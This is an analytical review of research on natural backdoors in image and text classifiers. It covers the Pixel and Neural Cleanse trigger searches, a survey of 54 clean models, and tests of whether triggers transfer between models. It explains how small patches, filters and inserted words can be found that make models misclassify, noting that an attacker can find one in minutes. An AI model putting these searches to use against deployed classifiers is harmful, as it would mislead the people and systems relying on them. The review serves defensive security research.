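In *Neural Cleanse* the search adjusts the mask and the pattern together, and the trigger equation multiplies one by the other. At any position, a small change in the pattern δ affects the picture in proportion to the mask m, and a small change in m affects it in proportion to δ − x. When the penalty has pushed a mask value down to 0.01, the pattern at that position receives only 1% of the signal it would get at full strength, so the search has little chance of correcting a wrong colour there. While the colour is wrong, raising the mask does not help.

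*Neural Cleanse* also tends to find triggers that change many pixels slightly, as the toy example suggests. Tao and colleagues ran it ten times on a clean ResNet20 model to find a trigger that makes the model classify CIFAR-10 planes as dogs. A large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1, so those pixels kept at least 90% of their original value. One trigger changed 725 of the picture's 1,024 pixels and had an ASR of 66%. When the team removed the weakest changes first, the ASR began to fall quickly once about 150 pixels remained, which means that many of the faint changes contributed to the result.

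### How Pixel counts changed pixels

The natural way to measure a patch is to count the pixels it changes. A count is useless for gradient descent, though, because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes at all and is flat everywhere else. Tao and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation based on the function tanh, which climbs from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve and is almost flat at both ends. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it becomes

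s(b) = ½(tanh(b) + 1)

so that s(−3) is about 0.002, s(0) is 0.5 and s(3) is about 0.998. For each colour value of each pixel, the search adjusts two numbers, p for an increase and n for a decrease. The picture with the trigger is

x′ = clip(x + 255·s(p) − 255·s(n))

where "clip" cuts any result below 0 or above 255 back to the permitted range. When p and n are both −3, the two changes are each about 0.6 and cancel out, so the pixel stays as it was. Raising p to 3 while n stays at −3 adds about 254, which turns almost any value into the maximum.

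Using two numbers per colour value is less simple than using one, but it makes it easier for the search to leave a pixel unchanged. With a single number b, tanh(b) would run from the largest decrease to the largest increase, and "no change" would be at b = 0, where the curve is steepest. The search would rarely settle there because a slight change in b would alter the pixel. With two numbers, "no change" is at the flat end of both curves, so the search can stay there while it works on other pixels. It can still leave because the curve is never completely flat.

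The penalty uses the same curves with a gentler slope:

penalty = Σ [max s(p/10) + max s(n/10)]

The sum is over all positions in the picture, and each maximum is over the three colours at that position, so a pixel counts about once whether the trigger changes one colour or all three. As in *Neural Cleanse*, the program adjusts the penalty's weight during the search according to the ASR.

To see which parts of the design matter, the team removed them one at a time and repeated the plane-to-dog search ten times for each version. The full method needed 39 pixels on average and reached an ASR of 80%. Without the tanh penalty, it needed 46 pixels. When the search could only brighten pixels, it needed 85 and the ASR fell to 73%. With a single number for both increases and decreases, it changed all 1,024 pixels. Most of the benefit therefore comes from treating increases and decreases separately.

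Tao and colleagues also made a faster version that replaces the curve in the equation for x′ with a straight ramp and keeps tanh only in the penalty. It found natural triggers of equal quality in clean models, but the smooth curve was needed to find planted triggers. The team speculates that poisoned models have more complicated boundaries between classes because they must learn false labels as well as true ones.

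Pixel's triggers only partly fit the mask equation's definition of a patch. A full-strength change always sets a pixel to the same extreme value, but a weaker change adds to the pixel's original value, so the final colour depends on the picture. An attacker who edits image files can make both kinds of change, but a printed sticker could not reproduce the weaker kind exactly.

### How Pixel performed on clean models

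The main comparison used a clean ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The team tried to make the model classify images from two victim classes, loggerhead turtle and Persian cat, as each of four target classes: snowbird, robin, grouse and kangaroo. Besides *Neural Cleanse*, they tested two methods from research on adversarial examples. One was a targeted universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) with an ℓ∞ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The other, which they call CW after its inventors Carlini and Wagner, finds a change to all the pixels and then repeatedly drops the least important pixels from it.

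Each search used 50 training pictures of the victim class. For every method except UAP, the goal was an ASR of 90% on those pictures. The team then measured the ASR on that class's validation pictures. The table gives averages over the eight pairs of classes.

| Method | Changed pixels | ASR on new pictures | Minutes per trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 1,605 | 1% | 968 |
| UAP | 50,174 | 6% | 22 |
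| *Neural Cleanse* | 26,473 | 42% | 9.2 |
| Pixel | 578 | 62% | 4.3 |

*Neural Cleanse* changed just over half of the picture's 50,176 pixels, while Pixel changed 1.2%. For individual pairs, Pixel's triggers were 32 to 61 times smaller. This is a large improvement, though less than the "two orders of magnitude" that Tao and colleagues claim.

The gap between the 90% target and the 62% result shows how much a trigger can overfit the pictures used in the search. The 62% is a rough figure, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so each picture changes the ASR by two percentage points. CW did worst, and its triggers hardly worked on new pictures. CW also never restores a pixel it has discarded, so it cannot undo an early mistake.

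UAP's poor score is weak evidence about universal perturbations in general, because this test required a particular label and supplied only 50 pictures, compared with 10,000 in the 2016 experiments.

An attacker could shrink *Neural Cleanse*'s triggers to the size of Pixel's by removing their weakest changes, but the triggers would then work much less often on average. Over all 90 pairs of classes in a CIFAR-10 model, this trimming lowered the average ASR from 65.5% to 39.8%, while Pixel's triggers averaged 78.2%. For turtle to kangaroo, the ASR fell from 28% to 22%, compared with 70% for Pixel's trigger of the same size.

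However, the advantage depends on the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, trimming lowered *Neural Cleanse*'s average ASR only from 76.6% to 75.9%, not far below Pixel's 83.2%. Tao and colleagues suggest that digits are simple enough for a few pixels to form the shape of another digit.

CW also did much better on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Its triggers were only 17% larger than Pixel's on average, and for a few pairs they were the same size. However, its ASR was about 28% lower than Pixel's, and each search took about 11 times as long.

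The team also tested whether the triggers still work after small changes to the picture, which any attack through a camera would involve. Most *Neural Cleanse* triggers stopped working almost completely when the team shrank the picture to 96% of its size or rotated it by 2 degrees. Pixel's triggers were more robust, and for the kangaroo class the ASR stayed around 40% under most of the changes.

In a further test, the team slightly rescaled and rotated the pictures during the search to make the triggers robust to such changes. They again used turtles as the victim class, with the same four targets. On unaltered test pictures, both methods now had an average ASR of 80.5%. The team had increased the number of search pictures from 50 to 100 for these robustness tests, so the 20-point lead in the table may be partly due to the small sample.

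Averaged over all the rescalings and rotations, the ASR was 43.8% for Pixel's triggers, 30.6% for *Neural Cleanse*'s triggers, and 17.3% for trimmed versions of *Neural Cleanse*'s triggers. Even Pixel's triggers were fragile under larger changes, with an ASR of 6% to 34%, depending on the target class, when the picture was shrunk to 80% of its size. All of these tests edited image files, so they don't cover lighting, viewing angle and the other conditions that affect a real photograph.

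Pixel was 2.15 times as fast as *Neural Cleanse*. Its turtle-to-kangaroo search took 4.3 minutes on the server and 5.4 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer with a single graphics card. An attacker can therefore find one trigger within minutes on a desktop, but a defender checking every pair of ImageNet classes would need about eight years at 4.3 minutes per pair, unless many searches ran in parallel.

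### A general search for other kinds of trigger

Pixel, ABS and *Neural Cleanse* mainly look for fixed pixel patterns. To study natural backdoors more broadly, Tao and colleagues built a framework that also covers triggers such as filters and patterns that move from picture to picture. It still combines a loss for reaching the target class with a penalty for the trigger's size, but both are more flexible.

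The framework represents a trigger in one of two forms. In pixel space, it uses the usual equation with a mask and a pattern, either of which may be generated by a small network that takes the image as input. For changes that affect the whole image, it uses the encoder and decoder that produce natural style triggers, and the search adjusts only the layer between them. The encoder and decoder can be trained on a common dataset such as ImageNet, so scanning another model doesn't require training new ones.

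The penalty compares the size of the change with the largest size allowed, β:

penalty = k·[Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) / β]^b, with b > 1

The numerator is the distance used in the formal definition of a backdoor. The constant k scales the penalty, and b sets how steeply it rises with trigger size. For example, with k = 1 and b = 10, the penalty is 0.001 for a trigger at half the permitted size, 0.35 at 90%, 1 at the limit, and 6.2 for a trigger 20% over the limit.

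*Neural Cleanse* penalizes every unit of mask equally, so its search always favors a smaller trigger. The framework's steep penalty has little effect on a trigger well inside the size limit, so the search can focus on raising the ASR. This suits a study that only required natural triggers to be no larger than planted ones. But the trigger that the framework finds may not be the smallest that would work, so its size is not a reliable measure of the model's weakest point.

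In the 2022 version of the study, Tao and colleagues adapt the framework to four groups of triggers, which they take from published attacks.

| Triggers | Form of the trigger | What the penalty measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patches, patterns that vary with the picture, composites of two pictures | Mask and pattern | Number of changed pixels |
| Warps, faint noise that encodes a hidden message | Encoder and decoder | ℓ2 distance between the pictures |
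| Blended patterns, reflections, stripes | Mask and pattern | Largest mask value |
| Photographic filters, sunrise style | Encoder and decoder | ℓ2 distance between the pictures' features |

For a simple patch, the mask and pattern are constants, and the search is close to *Neural Cleanse* with a different penalty. For a composite, the scanner sets the mask in advance to zeros for one half of the picture and ones for the other. For a pattern that moves around, one small network produces the mask and another produces the pattern. The search adjusts the weights of those networks, so it has to find a rule for making triggers rather than just a set of pixel values.

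The framework can also search for kinds of trigger that no attacker had yet planted. Tao and colleagues tried one based on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail. They applied the mask and pattern to the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels, then converted the result back into a picture. In 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, this search found triggers with an average ASR of 89.4%. The triggers look like raindrops or ripples on water when added to pictures.

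Before searching clean models, the team tested the framework on models with planted backdoors, where they knew a trigger existed. Most of the triggers it recovered looked much like the planted ones. The resemblance was weak for composites and hidden messages, but the recovered triggers still had very high ASRs. Without this test, a failure to find a trigger in a clean model could just have meant that the framework did not work.

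### What a failed search proves

A successful search produces a trigger that anyone can test on new pictures, so it does not matter how the algorithm found it. The smallest trigger that works can be no larger than this one, though a better search might find a smaller one.

A failed search shows only that one algorithm did not find a working trigger of one form, from the starting points and pictures it had and in the time allowed. In a test that sought a trigger to make a model classify turtles as kangaroos, CW took 18 hours and produced a trigger with an ASR of 0%. *Neural Cleanse* reached 28% on the same model, and Pixel found a trigger with an ASR of 70% in about four minutes.

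It is easy to prove that the toy classifier has no two-pixel trigger that flips more than 40% of the pictures, because no pixel lowers the margin by more than 0.9. The same proof doesn't work for a deep network, where a pixel has no fixed effect because its effect depends on the other pixels. Trying every patch is also infeasible. A 22-by-22 patch in one fixed place has 1,452 colour values with 256 settings each, so there are about 10^3,497 possible patches.

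Sun and colleagues proposed a method that reveals planted triggers by smoothing a model's output. The method failed on clean models, which they took as a sign that such models are safe from it. When Tao and colleagues ran it on a clean ImageNet model, the triggers it found had an attack success rate of only about 2%. But other searches find patches that work in clean ImageNet models, so the low rate reflects the method's limits and cannot show that a model has no natural backdoor.

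The same caution applies to the claim by Tao and colleagues that natural warp triggers do not occur. Their evidence is stronger than that of most failed searches, because they had checked the framework on planted backdoors and the highest ASR in any of the 20 clean models was 46.4%. Still, a planted trigger may be easier to find than a natural one, because training has made the model respond to it strongly. The adjustable layer is also poorly suited to representing a warp, because it is a convolution and treats every part of the picture alike, whereas a warp can shift one part left and another right. A search that adjusted the shifts themselves would test the claim more directly.

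## How common are natural backdoors, and how small are their triggers?

Natural backdoors seem to be very common in convolutional image classifiers. Tao and colleagues searched 54 publicly available clean models and reported 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The total includes both small patches and much larger changes, so the results for each type of trigger are more informative.

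### The models and the searches

Forty of the models classify images and the other 14 classify text. Of the image models, 20 were trained on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues drew the ImageNet models at random from the 36 normally trained ones on PyTorch's official website, and the CIFAR-10 models at random from 32 in two popular GitHub repositories. They published the random seed for both draws. The 40 image models cover 34 architectures from 15 families.

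Because the PyTorch models were drawn at random, we can also infer something about the ones that nobody searched. If four of the 36 had no natural backdoor, a random sample of 20 would miss all four only about 3% of the time. So probably no more than three of the 36 are free of natural backdoors by the survey's standard. The CIFAR-10 models are weaker evidence about unsearched models, since models from the same repository may well share a training recipe. All 40 image models are convolutional networks, so the figures may not apply to vision transformers.

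Tao and colleagues based their searches on 11 types of trigger from published attacks. They picked five or six random target classes for universal triggers, and three to five random pairs of victim and target classes for label-specific triggers. These samples cover at least half of the possible targets on CIFAR-10, but only about 0.5% of those on ImageNet and almost none of ImageNet's 999,000 pairs. They counted a trigger as valid if it was no larger than its planted counterpart, as in their definition of a backdoor.

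### Four ways to limit a trigger

The survey's search framework groups triggers into four classes, numbered I to IV. Each class has its own limit, which is supposed to keep the picture recognisable.

Class I limits the number of changed pixels. It includes patches, composites, "dynamic" triggers (whose pattern and position vary from picture to picture) and "input-aware" triggers (whose shape varies too). Class II limits the overall change, measured by the ℓ2 norm, and includes warps (WaNet) and hidden messages ("invisible" triggers). Class III limits the largest change at any one pixel and includes blends, imitation reflections and SIG, which adds wavy stripes. Class IV limits the change in the picture's features and includes filters and DFST, which applies a sunrise style.

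Which of two triggers is smaller can depend on the measure. In a greyscale image of 1,024 pixels, a patch that changes 61 pixels by 100 each has an ℓ2 norm of about 781, and an overlay that changes every pixel by 20 has an ℓ2 norm of 640. A limit of 100 changed pixels would allow the patch and rule out the overlay, but a limit of 50 on the largest change would do the opposite. The four limits can't be converted into one another, so a higher ASR for one class may only mean that its limit is looser.

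The limits also differ a lot within Class I. In the planted examples that Tao and colleagues use for comparison, the patch and dynamic triggers each cover 6.0% of the picture, the input-aware trigger 2.8% and the composite trigger 50%. On a CIFAR-10 picture, 6% is about 61 pixels, roughly an 8-by-8 square, while 50% is 512 pixels. The search can also choose the content of those pixels freely, so the natural composite trigger is little more than a very large patch.

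### Success rates on CIFAR-10

The table gives average ASRs over the 20 CIFAR-10 models. For each model, Tao and colleagues took the best result among the targets or pairs they tried. The label-specific figures come from the 2022 preprint. The last column counts the models whose best universal trigger reached 80%.

| Trigger | What the limit applies to | Universal ASR | Label-specific ASR | Models at 80% or more |
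|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Number of pixels | 88.31% | 94.52% | 17 |
| Dynamic | Number of pixels | 83.58% | 89.22% | 13 |
| Input-aware | Number of pixels | 57.73% | 46.99% | 1 |
| Composite | Number of pixels | 99.95% | 99.96% | 20 |
| WaNet | Overall change | 31.50% | 44.50% | 0 |
| Invisible | Overall change | 95.53% | 91.22% | 19 |
| Blend | Largest change | 86.39% | 94.67% | 14 |
| Reflection | Largest change | 79.72% | 83.92% | 11 |
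| SIG | Largest change | 68.65% | 73.45% | 3 |
| Filter | Features | 67.99% | 81.2% | 3 |
| DFST | Features | 89.78% | 96.64% | 17 |

The label-specific figure for filters is a correction. The preprint prints an average of 68.31%, but the 20 results above it average 81.2%.

The patch row is the strongest evidence that natural backdoors are common. All 20 models had a universal patch trigger with an ASR of at least 75.89%, the figure for Inception-v3. Excluding the 10% of test pictures that already belong to the target class, the average patch made the models classify about 87% of pictures as that class.

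Reporting only the best target raises the ASR figures, and raises them more when the targets differ more. If ASRs follow a normal distribution, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For five targets with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the best would average about 87%.

Reporting only the best targets seems to inflate success rates slightly for patch triggers. Tao and colleagues report in the preprint that almost all the universal patch triggers on CIFAR-10 exceeded 80%. The inflation is larger for dynamic triggers, where the best targets average 83.58% but the median was around 70% for most models. Choosing the best target works for an attacker who will accept any wrong class, but not for one who needs a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign.

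No model in the survey resists every type of trigger. Inception-v3 had the lowest ASR for patches but reached 94.94% for blend triggers. One VGG11 model had the highest ASR for patches, 95.54%, and the lowest for filters, 29.51%.

Tao and colleagues suggest that input-aware, SIG and filter triggers vary more because they exploit weaknesses specific to an architecture. That can't be the whole explanation, because the survey's two VGG11 models also differ from each other. The second had the higher ASR for filters, at 94.41%, but the first had the higher ASR for label-specific filters, at 88.4% compared with 81.7%. Differences in training and luck in the search may both contribute.

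The WaNet row gives another reason to doubt the claim that natural warps do not occur. The label-specific search did better than the universal one, exceeding 50% on five models and reaching 60.76% on a MobileNetV2. A trigger that did nothing would score close to zero in this search, because the model already classifies few images of the victim class as the target class. The average of 44.50% is only slightly below the 46.99% for input-aware triggers, which Tao and colleagues count as natural backdoors.

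### Patches on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Tao and colleagues show the spread of results for each model instead of averages. Almost all the universal patch triggers had an ASR above 80%. This is more striking than a similar figure on CIFAR-10, because the baseline is about 0.1% instead of 10%. The search used only 300 pictures, so most of the 1,000 classes had no pictures in the search. The triggers still worked on most of the 50,000 validation pictures, so they depend little on what the picture shows.

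Other types of trigger were less consistently effective. Dynamic triggers had lower ASRs than patches, which Tao and colleagues attribute to their changing position. Invisible triggers had very high ASRs in many cases, unsurprisingly, since they can change every pixel. Feature-space triggers were common, but on some ImageNet models the search found no universal one.

Tao and colleagues developed several of the scanners and the hardening method that their survey tests, so independent evidence would be valuable. Brown and colleagues provided some in 2017 with adversarial patches that also steered clean ImageNet models towards one chosen class, although these patches had to be larger and worked from random positions. One aim of Reese and colleagues' programme is to study how common natural trojans are in networks trained under various conditions. This would add to the survey, because Tao and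 colleagues mostly tested existing models without varying how they were trained.

### What the count of 315 includes

In both versions of the paper, Tao and colleagues state a size limit for valid triggers but no minimum ASR. The number of natural backdoors depends heavily on the minimum chosen. The CIFAR-10 results for universal triggers cover 220 combinations of model and trigger type, and the next table shows how many would count as natural backdoors at three ASR thresholds.

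| Minimum ASR | All 11 types (of 220) | Without composites (of 200) | Patches only (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 185 | 165 | 20 |
| 80% | 118 | 98 | 17 |
| 90% | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% cuts the number of backdoors counted by more than half. Excluding the composite type lowers the count by 20 at every threshold, because composite backdoors succeed on every model.

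The claim that every model has at least one natural backdoor is better supported than the total. For the CIFAR-10 models, patches alone make the claim true at any threshold up to 75%. Composites alone would also make it true, but that would not be very interesting.

It is also unclear what counts as one backdoor. The Pixel scanner found 65, all patches, in a survey with only 40 image models, so the count must include several patches for some models, perhaps with different targets, or a universal and a label-specific one. Nobody can turn the total of 315 into a success rate for the searches without knowing what was counted. The average across 54 models is 5.8 per model, but a model with six natural backdoors might have six small patches or one trigger of each of six different types.

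The total also stayed at 315 backdoors when the number of models fell from 56 in the preprint to 54 in the 2024 version. The two missing models analyse binary code, the form in which a computer runs a program. One compares pieces of code and the other predicts the names of functions. According to the preprint, both have backdoors that need only five extra instructions to reach an ASR above 80%. Removing these models should have lowered the total by at least two, unless the total covered only the image models from the start. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion, but it is another reason not to rely on the exact number.

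### The comparison with older scanners

Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors with a high attack success rate, ABS found 53 and Pixel found 65, compared with 315 for Tao and colleagues' own framework.

This shows that the framework covers more types of trigger, but not that it is better at finding patches. The three scanners found only patches because they search for little else, so they would naturally find fewer triggers than a framework that searches for 11 types. The useful comparison would be between 65 and the number of patches among the 315, but Tao and colleagues do not break the total down by type.

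The three older figures are more comparable with one another because they concern the same kind of trigger. Pixel found 2.7 times as many triggers as *Neural Cleanse*, so a survey using only *Neural Cleanse* would have greatly underestimated how common natural patches are. A better search than Pixel might find still more.

### The text models

The 14 text models come from a popular public collection. Five classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, five do the same for Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four sort news stories into four topics. A trigger here consists of words inserted into the text, and its size is the number of inserted words.

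Gradient descent cannot change one word into another in small steps, so the search methods treat each trigger word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary. They adjust the weights to lower the loss while pushing each mixture towards a single word.

Most triggers for film reviews had an attack success rate above 80% with no more than ten words. Four-word triggers exceeded 94% on three of the Rotten Tomatoes models, and triggers of two to six words exceeded 90% on the news models. A single word reached 84.78% on one IMDB model.

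The two-class tasks make these figures look somewhat better than they are. Tao and colleagues do not separate universal from label-specific triggers for film reviews, and they evaluate on the whole test set. If that set includes reviews that already have the target label, a trigger that did nothing would score about 50%, and an ASR of 84.78% would mean that the trigger word flipped about 70% of the remaining reviews.

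The trigger word "tomatoes" can make a positive review come out as negative, which is plainly an error. Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", makes negative reviews come out as positive. A reader would still see that the review is negative, but the added words do express praise, so the model's mistake is easier to understand.

### How small the triggers are

The survey is better evidence of how often triggers work than of how small they can be, because its penalty hardly shrinks a trigger that is already well inside the size limit. For an ImageNet patch, a 6% limit would allow about 3,000 pixels, or a 55-by-55 square, and a valid trigger could be any size below that.

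In individual cases, triggers can cover less than 4% of the image. On ImageNet, the VGG16 patch covers 0.9% and Pixel's label-specific triggers cover 1.2% on average. On CIFAR-10, Pixel's plane-to-dog triggers average 39 pixels, or 3.8% of the image.

Comparing trigger sizes by percentage across the two datasets can be misleading. The ImageNet triggers cover a smaller share of the picture but contain more than ten times as many pixels. In a CIFAR-10 picture, 0.9% would be only nine pixels.

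In the preprint, Tao and colleagues wrote that clean models are in many cases "even more vulnerable than trojaned models" because natural triggers are smaller. The 2024 version rightly drops this claim. The single-pixel trigger in *BadNets* is one counterexample, and another is the natural dynamic trigger for DenseNet-161, which is no smaller than the planted one.

The size of a trigger is hard to define for filters. The preprint shows natural filters that make a VGG16 and a ShuffleNetV2 classify as many as 98% of the victim class's pictures as the target class. These filters alter nearly every pixel, and the altered pictures look as if they have a mild photographic effect. Tao and colleagues measure a filter's size as the mean squared difference between an image encoder's outputs for the original and altered pictures. This measure allows a comparison with planted filters, but it does not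 measure how noticeable the effect is to a person.

### Why label-specific triggers seem to work less well

Tao and colleagues report that label-specific patches on ImageNet generally have lower attack success rates than universal ones, and the preprint reports the same for CIFAR-10. This is surprising because a label-specific trigger only has to change how the model classifies pictures of one class, which should be easier than doing so for every class. Tao and colleagues suggest that a label-specific trigger exploits the features that distinguish two particular classes, and that some models may have learned more robust features for the pairs tested.

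Simple arithmetic makes this explanation unlikely. Suppose a universal trigger has an ASR of A on a test set with K classes of equal size. Even if all the target class's own pictures count as successes, the average ASR over the other classes is at least

(K × A − 1) / (K − 1)

If every target-class image is still classified as the target, an ASR of 90% over all CIFAR-10 images means a success rate of (10 × 0.9 − 1)/9, or 88.9%, on images from the other classes. For the VGG16 patch on ImageNet, this rate is 93.81%, compared with a universal ASR of 93.82%.

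The universal VGG16 patch already works on at least half of the pictures in at least 881 of the 999 possible victim classes, however its failures are distributed. It failed on about 3,090 of the 50,000 validation pictures. Each class has 50 pictures, so the patch must fail on at least 26 to miss more than half of a class, and 3,090 failures are enough for that in at most 118 classes.

A label-specific search can also return the universal trigger, so for a given target and size limit, the best label-specific trigger works at least as well on the victim class as the universal one. If a model's features for some pair of classes were robust enough to defeat every label-specific trigger, the universal trigger would fail on that victim class too.

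The choice of pairs is a more likely cause. Three to five pairs is a small sample, and their targets may differ from those in the universal tests. If Tao and colleagues used the same pairs for every model, one difficult pair would lower the results for all the models.

The pictures used in the search may also matter. Pictures of a single class resemble one another, so a trigger can overfit them more easily than the mixed pictures used in a universal search. On ImageNet, the ASR is also noisier for single classes, because it is measured on 50 pictures instead of 50,000.

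Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that alter the frequencies in an image. They found none that worked for two of the five pairs, but the search did well on the other three and on universal triggers.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this reading. When only the best pair for each model counts, label-specific triggers beat universal ones for nine of the 11 types, and for patches on 19 of the 20 models. The average pair still does worse than a universal trigger, as one would expect if a few bad searches or hard pairs lowered the average. A direct test would measure a universal trigger's ASR on each victim class separately, then start the label-specific search from that trigger instead of from random values. If the low ASRs disappeared, that would mean the search had caused them and that surveys starting from random values are missing natural backdoors.

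## Do natural backdoors come from the data, the architecture or the training?

The training data seems to strongly influence which natural triggers work on a model, but no experiment has yet shown that it determines whether a model has any. Tao and colleagues make the stronger claim that natural backdoors come primarily from the composition of the dataset, with architecture and training playing a smaller part. Most of their evidence comes from transfer tests, in which they build a trigger on some models and try it on others. If a trigger carries over, the models must share something that makes it work, but they usually share several things.

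### Triggers that carry over between models

The main transfer test used eight CIFAR-10 models from one GitHub repository. Tao and colleagues searched for triggers that worked on three of the models at once (VGG13, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet), so that the result would not depend on the quirks of a single model. They then tried the unchanged triggers on the other five models.

They built two pixel triggers, from the survey's Class I, and two feature-space triggers, from Class IV. Each kind had a universal version, with cats as the target class, and a label-specific version, which made the classifier label dogs as cats.

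Most of the triggers had an ASR above 70% on the five new models. The universal feature-space trigger did worst. On ResNet34, DenseNet169 and Inception-v3, it moved only about half of the test set to the target class, still far above the 10% baseline. Tao and colleagues suspect that all the models learned similar low-level features from the same dataset.

The dataset is a plausible source of the triggers, but the test has no comparison group. The eight models share a dataset, but they are also all convolutional networks, and they may share a training recipe because they come from the same repository. To attribute the triggers to the dataset, one would have to show that they fail, or at least work much less well, on models trained on different photographs of the same ten classes.

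Two features of the design also favour transfer. First, searching on three models at once favours general triggers. If each model had ten good triggers and only one worked on all three, the search would tend to return that one. The high ASRs therefore show that shared triggers exist, but not that most triggers are shared. Second, cats and dogs look alike, so classifiers often confuse them even without a trigger.

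Based on this test, Tao and colleagues called the dataset "an important root cause" in their 2022 preprint. In the 2024 version, they changed this to the slightly more cautious "an important factor".

### Models trained on overlapping data

The 2024 version adds a test that varies the data. Tao and colleagues trained three models, each on a random 80% of the training pictures, and searched each one for a pixel trigger, using the same victim and target classes each time. They then tried every trigger on all three models.

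| Trigger built on | ASR on model 0 | ASR on model 1 | ASR on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.3% |
| Model 1 | 85.9% | 91.8% | 91.5% |
| Model 2 | 81.6% | 80.9% | 93.1% |

Triggers had an average ASR of 93.4% on the model they came from and 88.2% on the other two, a drop of only about five percentage points. The trigger from model 0 worked slightly better on model 2 than on model 0.

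However, the three models had very similar data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and each subset contains 40,000 of them. A picture in one subset has an 80% chance of being in another, so two models share about 32,000 pictures. Any two subsets must share at least 30,000. If the models also had the same architecture and recipe, as seems likely, it would be surprising if their triggers did not carry over.

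Training two models on separate halves of the dataset, with no pictures in common, would be more informative. If triggers from one model still worked on the other, they would have to depend on something found throughout the dataset rather than on particular pictures. The test would still provide little evidence about the role of architecture.

The colour of the triggers is better evidence. All three were mostly blue, although each came from a separate search. Three searches are unlikely to agree on a colour by chance, so the models probably depend on the same feature. This may be because blue is more common in training pictures of the target class than in those of the victim class. Measuring the colours in the dataset would test this explanation.

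### Families of architectures

Architectures come in families, such as VGG and ResNet, whose members share an overall structure but differ in details such as the number of layers. Tao and colleagues built triggers on two members of a family, then tried them on other members and on models from other families. The three pairs were ResNet18 and ResNet50, VGG11 and VGG16, and DenseNet121 and DenseNet169.

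Triggers built on VGG models had high attack success rates on every VGG model and much lower rates on other architectures. The exception was the label-specific pixel trigger, which worked across architectures. The DenseNet results were similar. Triggers from the ResNet models worked reasonably well on ResNet34 and less well on VGG11 and VGG13, but the two pixel triggers remained effective on VGG19 and DenseNet121.

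Tao and colleagues suggest that these two pixel triggers exploit features that models with more parameters usually learn. This explanation does not fit DenseNet121, which has far fewer parameters than VGG11. Depth fits the results better, since VGG11 and VGG13 have the fewest layers of the models involved.

They argue from these results that a trigger built on a diverse enough set of architectures would work on all models, so the problem must lie more in the data. This doesn't follow. Every model in the test learned from the same dataset, so the dataset cannot explain why a VGG trigger works on VGG models and fails on others. That difference must come from the architecture or from how the developers trained each model. A trigger that works on every architecture could exploit the data or something that all convolutional networks have in common.

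The survey of 20 CIFAR-10 models provides a second kind of evidence, because Tao and colleagues ran a new search on each model. The best universal patches average 94.4% on the six VGG models, 90.3% on the five ResNets, 83.1% on the three ShuffleNets and 78.4% on the two MobileNets. All the models use the same dataset, so architecture probably affects how well patches work, although the developers' training recipes may also have differed.

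The survey's two VGG11 models differ widely for filters but by only about one percentage point for patches, and its two VGG13 models differ by less than that for patches. For the sunrise-style trigger, the gap is 24 points between the VGG11 models and 15 between the VGG13 models. Unless these gaps are due to luck in the search, feature-space triggers depend more on the details of training than patches do.

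### A vision transformer

The clearest evidence that architecture matters comes from comparing a vision transformer with a ResNet-50. Tao and colleagues trained the transformer on CIFAR-10 and built triggers for both models. The ResNet-50 triggers rarely worked on the transformer, but the transformer's triggers worked somewhat better on the ResNet-50. For example, a trigger that made dogs get classified as cats had an attack success rate of 80.4% on the transformer and 72.4% on the ResNet-50.

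The transformer's trigger showed features of the target class, while the ResNet-50 trigger looked like random pixels. Tao and colleagues think this explains the asymmetry, because any good classifier must respond to a cat's features, but only some respond to a particular pattern of noise. They conclude that architecture has a limited effect when a trigger contains features of the target class.

That conclusion doesn't account for the noise-like triggers. Both models were trained on CIFAR-10, so if the dataset alone produced these triggers, they should have worked on the transformer too. They seem to depend on the combination of this data with a convolutional network. The triggers that do carry over are less surprising, because a patch that looks like part of a cat is reasonable evidence for the label "cat", even if a person would still see a dog.

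The universal perturbations in *X-Transfer Attacks* showed the same asymmetry in much larger models. This independent support is useful because the CIFAR-10 result comes from one transformer and includes figures for only one pair of classes. The 80.4% also shows that natural backdoors are not limited to convolutional networks, though one example can't show how common they are in transformers.

### Changing how a model is trained

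To test the effect of training, Tao and colleagues retrained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, changing one setting at a time and trying two alternatives for each. Every retrained model's accuracy stayed within 2% of the original's. They then applied the four triggers from the first transfer test.

| Setting | What it controls | Original value | Effect of changing it on the old triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
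| Batch size | Pictures used for each update of the weights | 256 | ASR about 20 points lower for all four |
| Epochs | Passes through the training set | 100 | Little |
| Learning rate | Size of each update | 0.01 | Little |
| Weight decay | How strongly training shrinks the weights | 0.01 | Little |
| Optimiser | Rule for turning gradients into updates | SGD | Noticeable for the universal pixel trigger |
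| Scheduler | How the learning rate changes during training | Warm-up, then cosine decline | Noticeable for the universal feature-space trigger |

Batch size made the largest difference, but batch sizes of 64 and 128 gave similar results. Even with these smaller batches, the triggers kept an ASR of around 50% or more.

The original model had an advantage in this comparison because the team built the triggers on it and two other models, so some drop in ASR on any new model would be unsurprising. But the ASRs hardly changed when the team altered the number of epochs, learning rate or weight decay, so retraining alone seems to reduce them little.

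A smaller batch also means more updates. With 50,000 pictures, 100 epochs take about 19,500 updates at a batch size of 256, 39,000 at 128 and 78,000 at 64. The number of updates is probably not the explanation, though, because it also changes with the number of epochs.

The larger problem is that the team tested old triggers on the retrained models. Suppose a trigger has an ASR of 95% on the original model and 75% on one retrained with small batches. If a fresh search on the retrained model found another trigger that reached 95%, small batches would have changed which trigger works without making the model less vulnerable. If the search found nothing better than 75%, small batches would have made the model less vulnerable. The transfer test would give the same result in both cases.

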